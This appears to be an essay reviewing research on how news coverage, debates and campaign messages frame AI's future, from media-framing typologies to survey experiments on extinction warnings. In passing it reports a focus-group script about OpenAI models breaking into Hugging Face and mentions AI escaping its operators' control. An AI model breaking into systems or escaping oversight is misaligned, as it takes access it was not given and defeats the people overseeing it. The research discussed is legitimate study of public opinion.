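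The best case for a divided press comes from *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, which compares newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India. It uses a typology that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal developed in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* from 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They pair each hope with a fear, and losing control can turn one into the other:

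- immortality, or much longer lives, with inhumanity, the loss of one's identity
- ease, a life free of work, with obsolescence, becoming redundant
- gratification, having one's desires fulfilled, with alienation, people no longer needing each other
- dominance, power over others, with uprising, AI turning on its makers

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* reports that British and American newspapers leaned toward dystopia, while Chinese and Indian ones leaned toward utopia. Stories in which technology brings salvation or catastrophe by its own momentum dominated over more nuanced ones. However, a typology made only of hopes and fears is bound to find them, and it has no natural category for an article about a mediocre chatbot. The labels are also broad. The "dystopian" themes in Britain and America were mainly job losses and misinformation, and the "utopian" ones in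 China and India included economic growth and technological leadership. These findings are good evidence that tone differs between countries, but weak evidence that newspapers present a choice between paradise and extinction.

Coverage changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Vicsek et al. and Zai et al. had stopped collecting data before then. Existential threat is near the top of the concerns in Graves-Sandriman's later sample, but Allaham et al., who cover a longer period and many more countries, rank it fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks. Part of this gap may come from the categories, since Allaham et al.'s top one, "societal risks", is broad enough to include many different harms. Britain also hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, which gave British newspapers a reason to write about catastrophe.

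Coverage in other countries didn't follow the British pattern. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* analyzed 1,466 articles and found a shift from concern to optimism after ChatGPT. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* analyzed 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages and found a strong emphasis on education, work and governance. Together, the studies suggest that two-outcome framing is a minor part of news coverage and that most articles are about what AI is doing now.

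### Where the extremes gather

Extreme futures could still dominate some parts of the news, most likely headlines. Morris's example is the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no date or probability, and some signatories may have had a small, distant risk in mind, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

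Vicsek and colleagues found grandiose promises in only a few articles. The promises took up one or two sentences and came from industry figures who were interviewed or quoted and had a stake in the product. The researchers' example of fear that humans might create something they can't govern comes from a *Washington Post* opinion piece. Columnists have more freedom to speculate than reporters, but one column isn't enough evidence that opinion pages are generally more extreme.

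Morris says traditional and social media both tend to amplify extreme views, but none of the studies in the table measured social media. Coxon's posts about AI killing everyone reached far more people than a typical newspaper article. A count of articles gives each one equal weight, so a kind of message that is rare in the count could still be the one most people see.

A researcher could test this by separately coding each article's headline, quotations and reporter's own words, and by marking opinion pieces. Coders should code the headline before reading the article. The researcher could then weight the results by audience size.

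The larger problem is that none of the samples in the table extends beyond October 2024, so they can't show how the press covered Coxon's resignation or the months that followed. The share of articles that mention extinction very likely rose in September 2026. Sampling only that month would exaggerate the change, so a fair update would take random days from the whole year and compare the months before and after the resignation.

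### Morris's four types

Morris's VET framework, published in June 2026, is an attempt to sort statements about AI more finely. The letters stand for valence (how good or bad AI seems), effectiveness (how capable it seems) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and affect society). Morris uses them to describe four common narratives:

| Type | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
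| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Her main examples are books, essays and newsletters by advocates, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's book defending the doom position and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay defending the normalcy position. These examples show that the four positions exist, but not how often the press repeats them, because she didn't code a sample of news coverage.

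Nielsen's article on AI coverage makes a demanding test, because it reports several people's views. These are four of the claims in it:

| Claim | Whose view | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | People whose claims Nielsen calls wild | Negative | Strong | Not stated | Doom |
| AI can solve nearly any problem | British coverage, according to earlier research | Positive | Strong | Not stated | Hype |
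| Discrimination and heavy energy use are problems already | The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt | Negative | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| The press accepts too many industry claims about AI | Nielsen | Not stated | Doubtful | Not stated | Denial or normalcy |

A coder who had to choose one type for the whole article would probably pick denial, the closest fit for someone who distrusts the industry's claims. But Nielsen never says that AI is weak or that progress will be slow. A keyword search would be even less accurate, because the article contains "killer robots", "extinction" and "existential", although Nielsen argues that such stories don't dominate the news.

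The three scales are therefore more useful than the four types. Each scale has two ends, so together they allow eight combinations, but Morris names only four. She also puts effectiveness and trajectory on one axis of her chart, because the two usually go together. That leaves no place for gradual disempowerment, which combines strong effectiveness with a slow trajectory. Kapoor and colleagues' view doesn't fit the chart either, since they expect fast progress but slow effects.

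Morris's doom category is also very wide. It includes both extinction by a superintelligent system and catastrophic misuse by people, so it partly repeats the problem with "utopia or extinction". And a single scale from bad to good can't distinguish a mixed outcome from one in which little happens.

Gilardi and colleagues, whose work *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarizes, proposed a different set of four categories: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that development should speed up), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Unlike VET, their scheme has a place for Weiss-Blatt's concerns, but it has none for people who think AI doesn't work. Morris objects that "balanced" makes a view sound correct and would be applied to normalcy, which she thinks underestimates the speed of change. Her own labels have the opposite fault, since few people would describe their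 views as "denial" or "hype".

A coder can avoid most of this by scoring the three scales separately, allowing "not stated" as a score, and recording the outcome and the speaker. Anyone who still wants types can build them from the scores afterward and report how many articles fit no type.

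## Finding out why a debate has split in two

Most people and most news articles don't fit into two camps, yet arguments about AI often seem to have only two sides. The cause could be the way people summarize evidence, the formats they argue in, what they stand to gain, the groups they belong to, or an assumption that both sides share. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding a third speaker to a debate, for example, won't help if all three start from the same mistaken premise. Some splits need no remedy, because people really disagree or because the decision, like a vote on a bill, has only two answers.

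### How people summarize evidence

Binary bias is the tendency to sort evidence that varies by degree into two categories and then compare how much falls into each. The psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested it in six studies with 1,851 people, reported in *The Binary Bias* (2018). The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one study in which 605 participants were randomly assigned to read scientific reports, eyewitness testimony, social judgments or consumer reviews. Each participant saw 17 claims about how two things were related, such as one that a new medicine made hunger twice as likely and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then rated their overall impression.

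Fisher and Keil compared these ratings with an "imbalance score", which counts a weak claim as much as a strong one:

imbalance score = number of positive claims − number of negative claims

People's ratings followed this score and also depended on the first claim they read. Fisher and Keil found the same tendency with bar charts, pie charts, dot plots and verbal descriptions. It also appeared when people evaluated menu prices or decided which factories emitted more carbon dioxide.

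In an invented example, five forecasters rate AI's effects from −10 to +10 and answer +1, +1, +1, +2 and −9. Four positive answers minus one negative answer gives an imbalance score of 3, which looks encouraging, but the average is −0.8. If the last forecaster had answered −1, the average would be +0.8 and the imbalance score would still be 3. Someone who used only the score would treat a forecast of catastrophe the same as a forecast of mild disappointment.

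Binary bias could therefore explain why people divide forecasts into good and bad, but not why the two groups are paradise and extinction. If anything, it leads people to give extreme forecasts too little weight. It better explains why people sort everyone into optimists and pessimists.

The effect seems fairly solid for the tasks in these studies because it appeared in so many formats, although the same two researchers ran all six studies. The examples come from medicine, shopping and pollution, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation. Researchers could easily test it directly by showing one of the two sets of forecasts above to half of a sample and the other set to the rest, then asking everyone for a summary. If the summaries barely differed, binary bias would be the likely reason.

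### Debates, interviews and headlines

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He had taken part in only one formal debate with an audience vote. His side won, but he didn't find it edifying, and one opponent had opened by calling his hair effeminate. He wrote that such events "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy", reward put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He thought people should bet on predictions that someone can check, not on who persuades a crowd.

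In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander agrees with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable and hoped to confront him about it. He also describes, with some comic exaggeration, how podcasters, debating societies and influencers flooded his inbox with offers to host the debate.

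Their disagreement is narrower than "doomer against skeptic" suggests. Pinker argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that anyone can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander replies that his own argument needs only the commonsense claim that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just short of human level. He lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when, as he reads them, Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, and it then did.

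That record favors Alexander on the pace of progress. It doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, because even a system that outperforms mathematicians can't provide the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

Pinker and Alexander both hold positions between the extremes. Pinker calls most extinction scenarios preposterous but accepts that AI's dangers are real. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, which means Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive. The satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) has Rand observe that both men consider AI dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban. They agree somewhat less than she suggests, since the satire also has Alexander favoring a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds if alignment research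 falls short. But she is probably right that the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they were arguing about.

Exchanging letters let each man answer the other's arguments at length, but it didn't make them less hostile. Alexander said he would deal with the arguments and then impugn Pinker's honor. Pinker opened his second reply by quoting the passage from the "race" ending of *AI 2027* in which nearly everyone dies. That passage puts the deaths in mid-2030, but Pinker then said *AI 2027* gave 2027, which was about six weeks away, as the most likely year.

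Headlines have even less room than debates. Quillette, the magazine that published both of Pinker's pieces, also ran an interview by Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. That is the title for search results and shared links, while the heading on the page is the milder "Jerry Kaplan on AI Doomers". The line below that heading introduces his view of where the real risks lie. A reader who sees only the link could miss half of what the interview is about, though one interview can't show how often editors use a stronger title for links.

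A different format can bring people closer together. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were ready to publish, and they convinced each other on many points. They hadn't converged like this in an earlier debate that used the same method, so private revision evidently doesn't guarantee agreement. Both also started out worried about AI, which must have helped. An experiment could randomly assign pairs of opponents to a private exchange or a staged debate with a vote, and ask for their probabilities before and after.

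### Who gains from hope and fear

Critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction is good for business. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects several versions of this argument. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Executives can present themselves as the only people able to handle the danger, and the rules they ask for may burden smaller rivals more than their own companies. Discussing a distant catastrophe can also leave less time to discuss copyright, surveillance and low pay. Media companies benefit too, because dramatic stories attract readers. Promises of paradise appeal to many of the same investors, so a company can gain from predicting either outcome.

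Others accuse people who warn about AI of having vested interests. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that call such warnings a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these attacks because they want AI left unregulated. He also grants that many well-funded groups are trying hard to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

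*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls the theories that AI safety is a corporate plot "clearly false". It cites the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, which covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Some people have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo put $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Dario Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

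All this is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but weaker evidence that their interests make no difference. Amodei could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still benefit when investors hear how powerful his product is. The survey shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that they are as worried as company staff. Bristow and colleagues' argument also doesn't require a plot, since they think well-meaning academics can promote companies' interests without intending to.

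People can also have an interest in being reassuring. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. The business people in Zai and colleagues' study were mostly euphoric when they invoked extreme futures, which suggests that before ChatGPT, companies found hope more useful than dread.

A person's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. When someone has a conflict of interest, it is sensible to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

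### The ethics and safety camps

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of its fiercest critics were researchers who also worked on AI's harms. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to existing harms.

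Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes in this dispute. "Ethics" researchers supposedly care about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, blame society for them, and dismiss talk of powerful AI as hype. "Alignment" researchers supposedly care about extinction, see it as a technical problem, and believe the hype. Calling these concerns "near term" and "long term" is also misleading, because discrimination will be around for a long time and an AI that nobody can control might do serious harm within a decade.

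Some of the differences are real. Bristow and colleagues think the groups disagree most about how likely AI is to escape human control. One group also tends to give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other to those who are worst off. But both want stronger regulation, distrust technology companies and worry that early design mistakes will be hard to reverse. Plenty of people, such as security specialists and open-source developers, belong to neither group.

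Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict to explain why the stereotypes persist. As people sort themselves into exclusive groups, they meet fewer opponents with unexpected views. Someone who partly agrees with the other side may keep quiet, believing that nobody else in their group shares that view. Suggested remedies include joint projects, tests of disputed claims, and "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side when they think it is right.

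The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is informal. *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, the version in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on AI ethics, acknowledges that the description of the stereotypes relies heavily on the press, blogs and social media posts. The full paper also withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of its sources.

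Two later studies tried to measure the split. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score how far AI ethics and AI safety papers engaged with the other field. Of the 3,536 papers it could read in full, 95.4% barely engaged with the other field, and 32 (0.9%) confronted it outright. Ethics papers did so more often (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%).

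Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. That reads too much into it, because a paper about noisy data may have no reason to mention discrimination. The scores are also only fairly reliable. The researchers' scores agreed poorly with the model's at first, at 0.48 and 0.38 after correcting for chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found them justified. Still, the result is so lopsided that it would hold even if many scores were wrong. It suggests that the two fields mostly ignore each other, which can let stereotypes last a long time.

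The fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI should follow, and this shared problem can lead to conflict as easily as to cooperation. Moral reasoning was a subject of about 31% of the papers that attacked the other field and the same share of those that tried to connect the two, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They classified 6,442 conference papers by keyword, then classified authors by their papers, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. But they also classified 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed, and it isn't obvious how both figures can be right.

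The arithmetic offers a clue. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher, were with someone from the same camp. For every collaboration across the divide, that makes about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This reproduces the overall figure without a mixed group. The calculation also can't have covered only "pure" authors, because someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. So it seems to have assigned the mixed authors, half of the total, to one camp or the other. Coauthors would also tend to get the same label even if nobody preferred their own side, because each paper they share counts toward both of their labels.

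Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures suggests a narrower gap between the two camps, and many researchers work in both. Within five steps of coauthorship, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers are connected to each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

### Assumptions that both sides share

A debate can also have two sides because both accept the same premise. If a superintelligent AI will control everything, its goals will decide everything, and the future will be either wonderful or terrible. Enthusiastic chief executives and some of their fiercest critics share this premise, which is why Kapoor and colleagues could put them in the same corner of a chart. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety research partly to Nick Bostrom, who stressed how much a benevolent superintelligence would differ from a catastrophic one. If AI's power has limits, outcomes such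 as misuse and slow change become possible again.

People can also share the premise that someone is bound to build such an AI. The blog post *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) finds it in two very different plans. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the idea that people who think their AI company is reckless should quit and warn the world. Alexander opposes relying on it. He wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when rivals are about to catch up. The post compares this with a technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic case for American dominance. Both the thoughtful plan and the belligerent one call for the good side to hurry.

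The comparison is fair to the fallback plan but not to Alexander's whole position. Mowshowitz (2026), who disagrees with him sharply in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, still notes that Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, so Alexander doesn't regard the race as inevitable. Alexander's reply to Pinker also assumes only that AI is more intelligent than people, not that it is all-powerful.

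Unlike a bias or a conflict of interest, a shared premise may be true. If nothing could limit a superintelligence, the future might really have only two possible outcomes. The premise leads to extreme outcomes, but people may believe in those outcomes for other reasons. To find out, researchers could ask a random half of a group of forecasters to assume that laws and physical processes will keep delaying even very capable AI. If the premise is why people expect extreme outcomes, that half should give intermediate outcomes a much higher probability than the other half does.

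### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Kind of evidence | Sign to look for | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary bias | Experiments on other subjects | Summaries barely change when a mild harm becomes a catastrophe | Giving averages and ranges instead of counting each side |
| Format | Observation of a few cases | The same people sound less opposed in long written pieces | Private revision, with no audience vote |
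| Interests | Observation, with disputed interpretations | Claims change when jobs or funding do | Evidence from people with nothing to gain |
| Group identity | Observation of papers and coauthors, plus argument | Each side describes the other as more extreme than it is | Joint projects and open agreement across camps |
| Shared premise | Argument | Both sides say that nothing can limit or stop AI | Forecasts made with and without the premise |

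Binary bias has the best evidence, but it explains the least about why the two outcomes are so extreme. The most direct explanation for the extremes is a shared premise, which has the weakest evidence. Formats probably strongly influence which arguments the public hears, but a handful of cases is too few to tell how much.

Several causes can also shape the same claim. For example, a researcher who assumes that AI will be all-powerful might describe two futures, an editor might put the worse one in the headline, and readers might then see the story as bad news. Fixing the headline would help those readers, but the researcher would still assume that AI will be all-powerful.

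The signs are most useful when checked one at a time. Pinker and Alexander replaced the staged debate with letters, which removed the audience and the vote, but they still disagreed about how far intelligence can make up for a lack of experiments, so the format didn't cause that part of their dispute. AI's record in fields that depend on slow physical tests, such as medicine, would be better evidence on that point than more letters.

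## Warning about AI: what different messages do to people's judgment

Someone who warns the public about AI may want people to have accurate beliefs, to worry more, to support a policy or to take action. A message that achieves one of these aims can work against another.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument, and then estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion, which gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, did worst at raising the estimates. The first estimates had averaged 24%, and a reader suggested that the argument did badly because it gave people who trusted the experts a reason to lower theirs. If that is right, the argument brought people closer to expert opinion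 and made them less worried.

People's support for political intervention on AI can also differ from their willingness to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In late 2024, they randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. They asked whether politicians should intervene and whether people would sign a petition on Change.org. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

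| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign any petition. The balanced statement also increased support, but it made people less willing to sign. Almost all of that drop came from a petition in favor of promoting AI, so a campaigner for worker protection would have lost very few willing signers by using the balanced statement.

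About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did when they got the link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later and found that the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. The statements they used were about jobs, so a warning about extinction might have different effects.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

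Critics of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training thought it distracted from harms AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

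One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Each headline came with its opening lines. Hoes and Gilardi started with real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

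In the first study, participants rated AI's capability to cause existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

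Reading headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, which are small changes of about 6% to 7% of the scale's length. Their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study could easily be due to chance once we allow for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants who read about catastrophe still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

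One result, however, fits what the critics would predict. In the second study, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The drop in the second study was therefore probably due to chance.

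Each participant saw the headlines once and answered immediately. People who read such headlines every week for years might tire of hearing about AI's harms or become more alert to all of them, and these experiments can't show which. The experiments also measured concern mainly with ratings, which let a person rate two problems as equally serious. The results are good evidence that extinction warnings don't make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs, but weak evidence about how newspapers use their space or lawmakers use their time.

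In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for a speaker, who can mention both current and apocalyptic risks in the same talk.

### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners usually want people to act, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warning of extinction is a poor way to achieve this. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. For each question, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions,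 so they saw each message a little over three times on average.

Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the 18 messages against one another, but it can't show which, if any, move people to act, because there was no control group and nobody measured what respondents did afterward. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

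The ranking also depends on the particular messages. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that left someone unsure of what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been neutral. Three better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score too, but it did badly in so many groups that wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

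Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI warnings. They also suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message of existential risk. This claim looks too strong after September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's posts drew a huge audience, though reading a post is much easier than contacting a representative.

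Hearing about a real incident may make an AI catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in, and many were horrified.

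Engagious, a consultancy, says the story had a sizable persuasive effect. But it had no control group, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The story may well have helped, though nobody can tell how much.

Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face incident, followed by several possible catastrophes, and finishing with specific policies. Those policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so someone who only wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures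 than to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

Trippenbach and colleagues likewise hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that a campaign about everyday harms could achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. An age limit might protect a teenager, but it would do nothing about an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

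### What an hour of argument can do

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

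The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

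The audience was self-selected, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Some may have given higher answers because they had just listened to Soares for an hour, though the survey was anonymous. There was also no control group, and a similar talk by a skeptic might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. Comparing the two talks would show how much of the change came from the argument and how much from hearing any confident speaker.

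People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject. This is good for campaigners but less clearly good for accuracy, because experts disagree widely about the risk and an hour is little time to settle the question.

Counterarguments seem to have had a stronger effect in AI Impacts' poll. In its first round, each argument for AI risk had counterarguments listed underneath. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The first group was very small, but the contrast suggests that a one-sided text raises concern partly by leaving out objections. At Harvard, Soares could answer the objections, which may be why they didn't lower the average there.

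The poll also included a control text whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, even though it contained no reason to fear AI and did little to raise their estimates. This is further evidence that a high "compelling" score, such as those in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, does not prove that a message persuades people.

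### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

Critics worry that words such as "thinks" and "decides" give people a false idea of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without humanlike language. For instance, some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

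Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favored little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" is therefore unlikely to change readers' minds about AI immediately, though small effects could still build up over years of reading about it.

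The content of the messages made more difference. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after, and gave them to everyone in the same order, so the later questions may simply have attracted gloomier answers. If the drop in confidence is real, using frightening texts to win support for safety tests could backfire, because readers might accept the danger and conclude that testing won't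 help.

### The FrameWorks advice

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people think about social issues, gives the most detailed advice on how to describe AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, explaining that people are involved at every stage, and using concrete examples of the harm that biased data can do.

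The FrameWorks Institute's research involved 8,255 people, including 7,867 in survey experiments. The other evidence comes from a pilot survey of 250 people, 100 short interviews and six group discussions with 36 people in total. The institute says in its methods supplement that it tested its messages from December 2022 to August 2024, but it dates the survey experiments from July 2022 to March 2023. Either way, people took part in the experiments before ChatGPT came out or within a few months of its release, and they may think differently about AI now.

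In the experiments, people read a short message or nothing, then answered questions. Compared with the control group, two messages about human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. Most of the messages were about bias and power, and none was about an AI takeover. The researchers also asked people about their support for policies and whether they thought society could reduce bias in AI. But the published graphs cover only beliefs about bias and human involvement, so they don't show that the messages make people more likely to demand regulation.

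#### Four mindsets or two

The FrameWorks report describes four mindsets, or sets of assumptions that people use when they think about AI. The institute's chief executive, Nat Kendall-Taylor, names only two, "utopic progress" and "unavoidable apocalypse", in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), an article published on 3 December.

| Mindset in the report | What people assume | Closest mindset in the article |
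|---|---|---|
| AI as innovation | Technology makes life easier and is basically good | Utopia, loosely |
| AI versus humans | AI is opposed to people and will replace them | Apocalypse, loosely |
| AI as a consumer product | AI is a luxury that some people can't afford | None |
| Bad actors, not rigged systems | AI is objective, so any harm is the fault of whoever misuses it | None |

Even the first two rows match only loosely. A person can like convenient technology without expecting utopia, or worry that AI will make people lazy without expecting it to kill anyone. The article reduces a varied set of assumptions to the same two outcomes as the usual debate, though it may also draw on later research, and a short opinion piece has to simplify.

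Kendall-Taylor worries most that both mindsets make the future seem inevitable. If nobody can stop AI, regulating it seems pointless. The article criticizes senators who describe Congress as far too slow for AI, and recommends reminding people that AI is a product that humans make and lawmakers can regulate. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address the two mindsets the article leaves out. Someone who blames every harm on bad actors may already think the future isn't inevitable and still see no reason to regulate AI companies.

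#### Does it help to say that AI isn't conscious?

FrameWorks also recommends saying that AI isn't aware or conscious the way humans are. In its interviews and group discussions, some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The recommended statement seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as something people can control. FrameWorks considers this a success because it lets people concentrate on problems such as bias.

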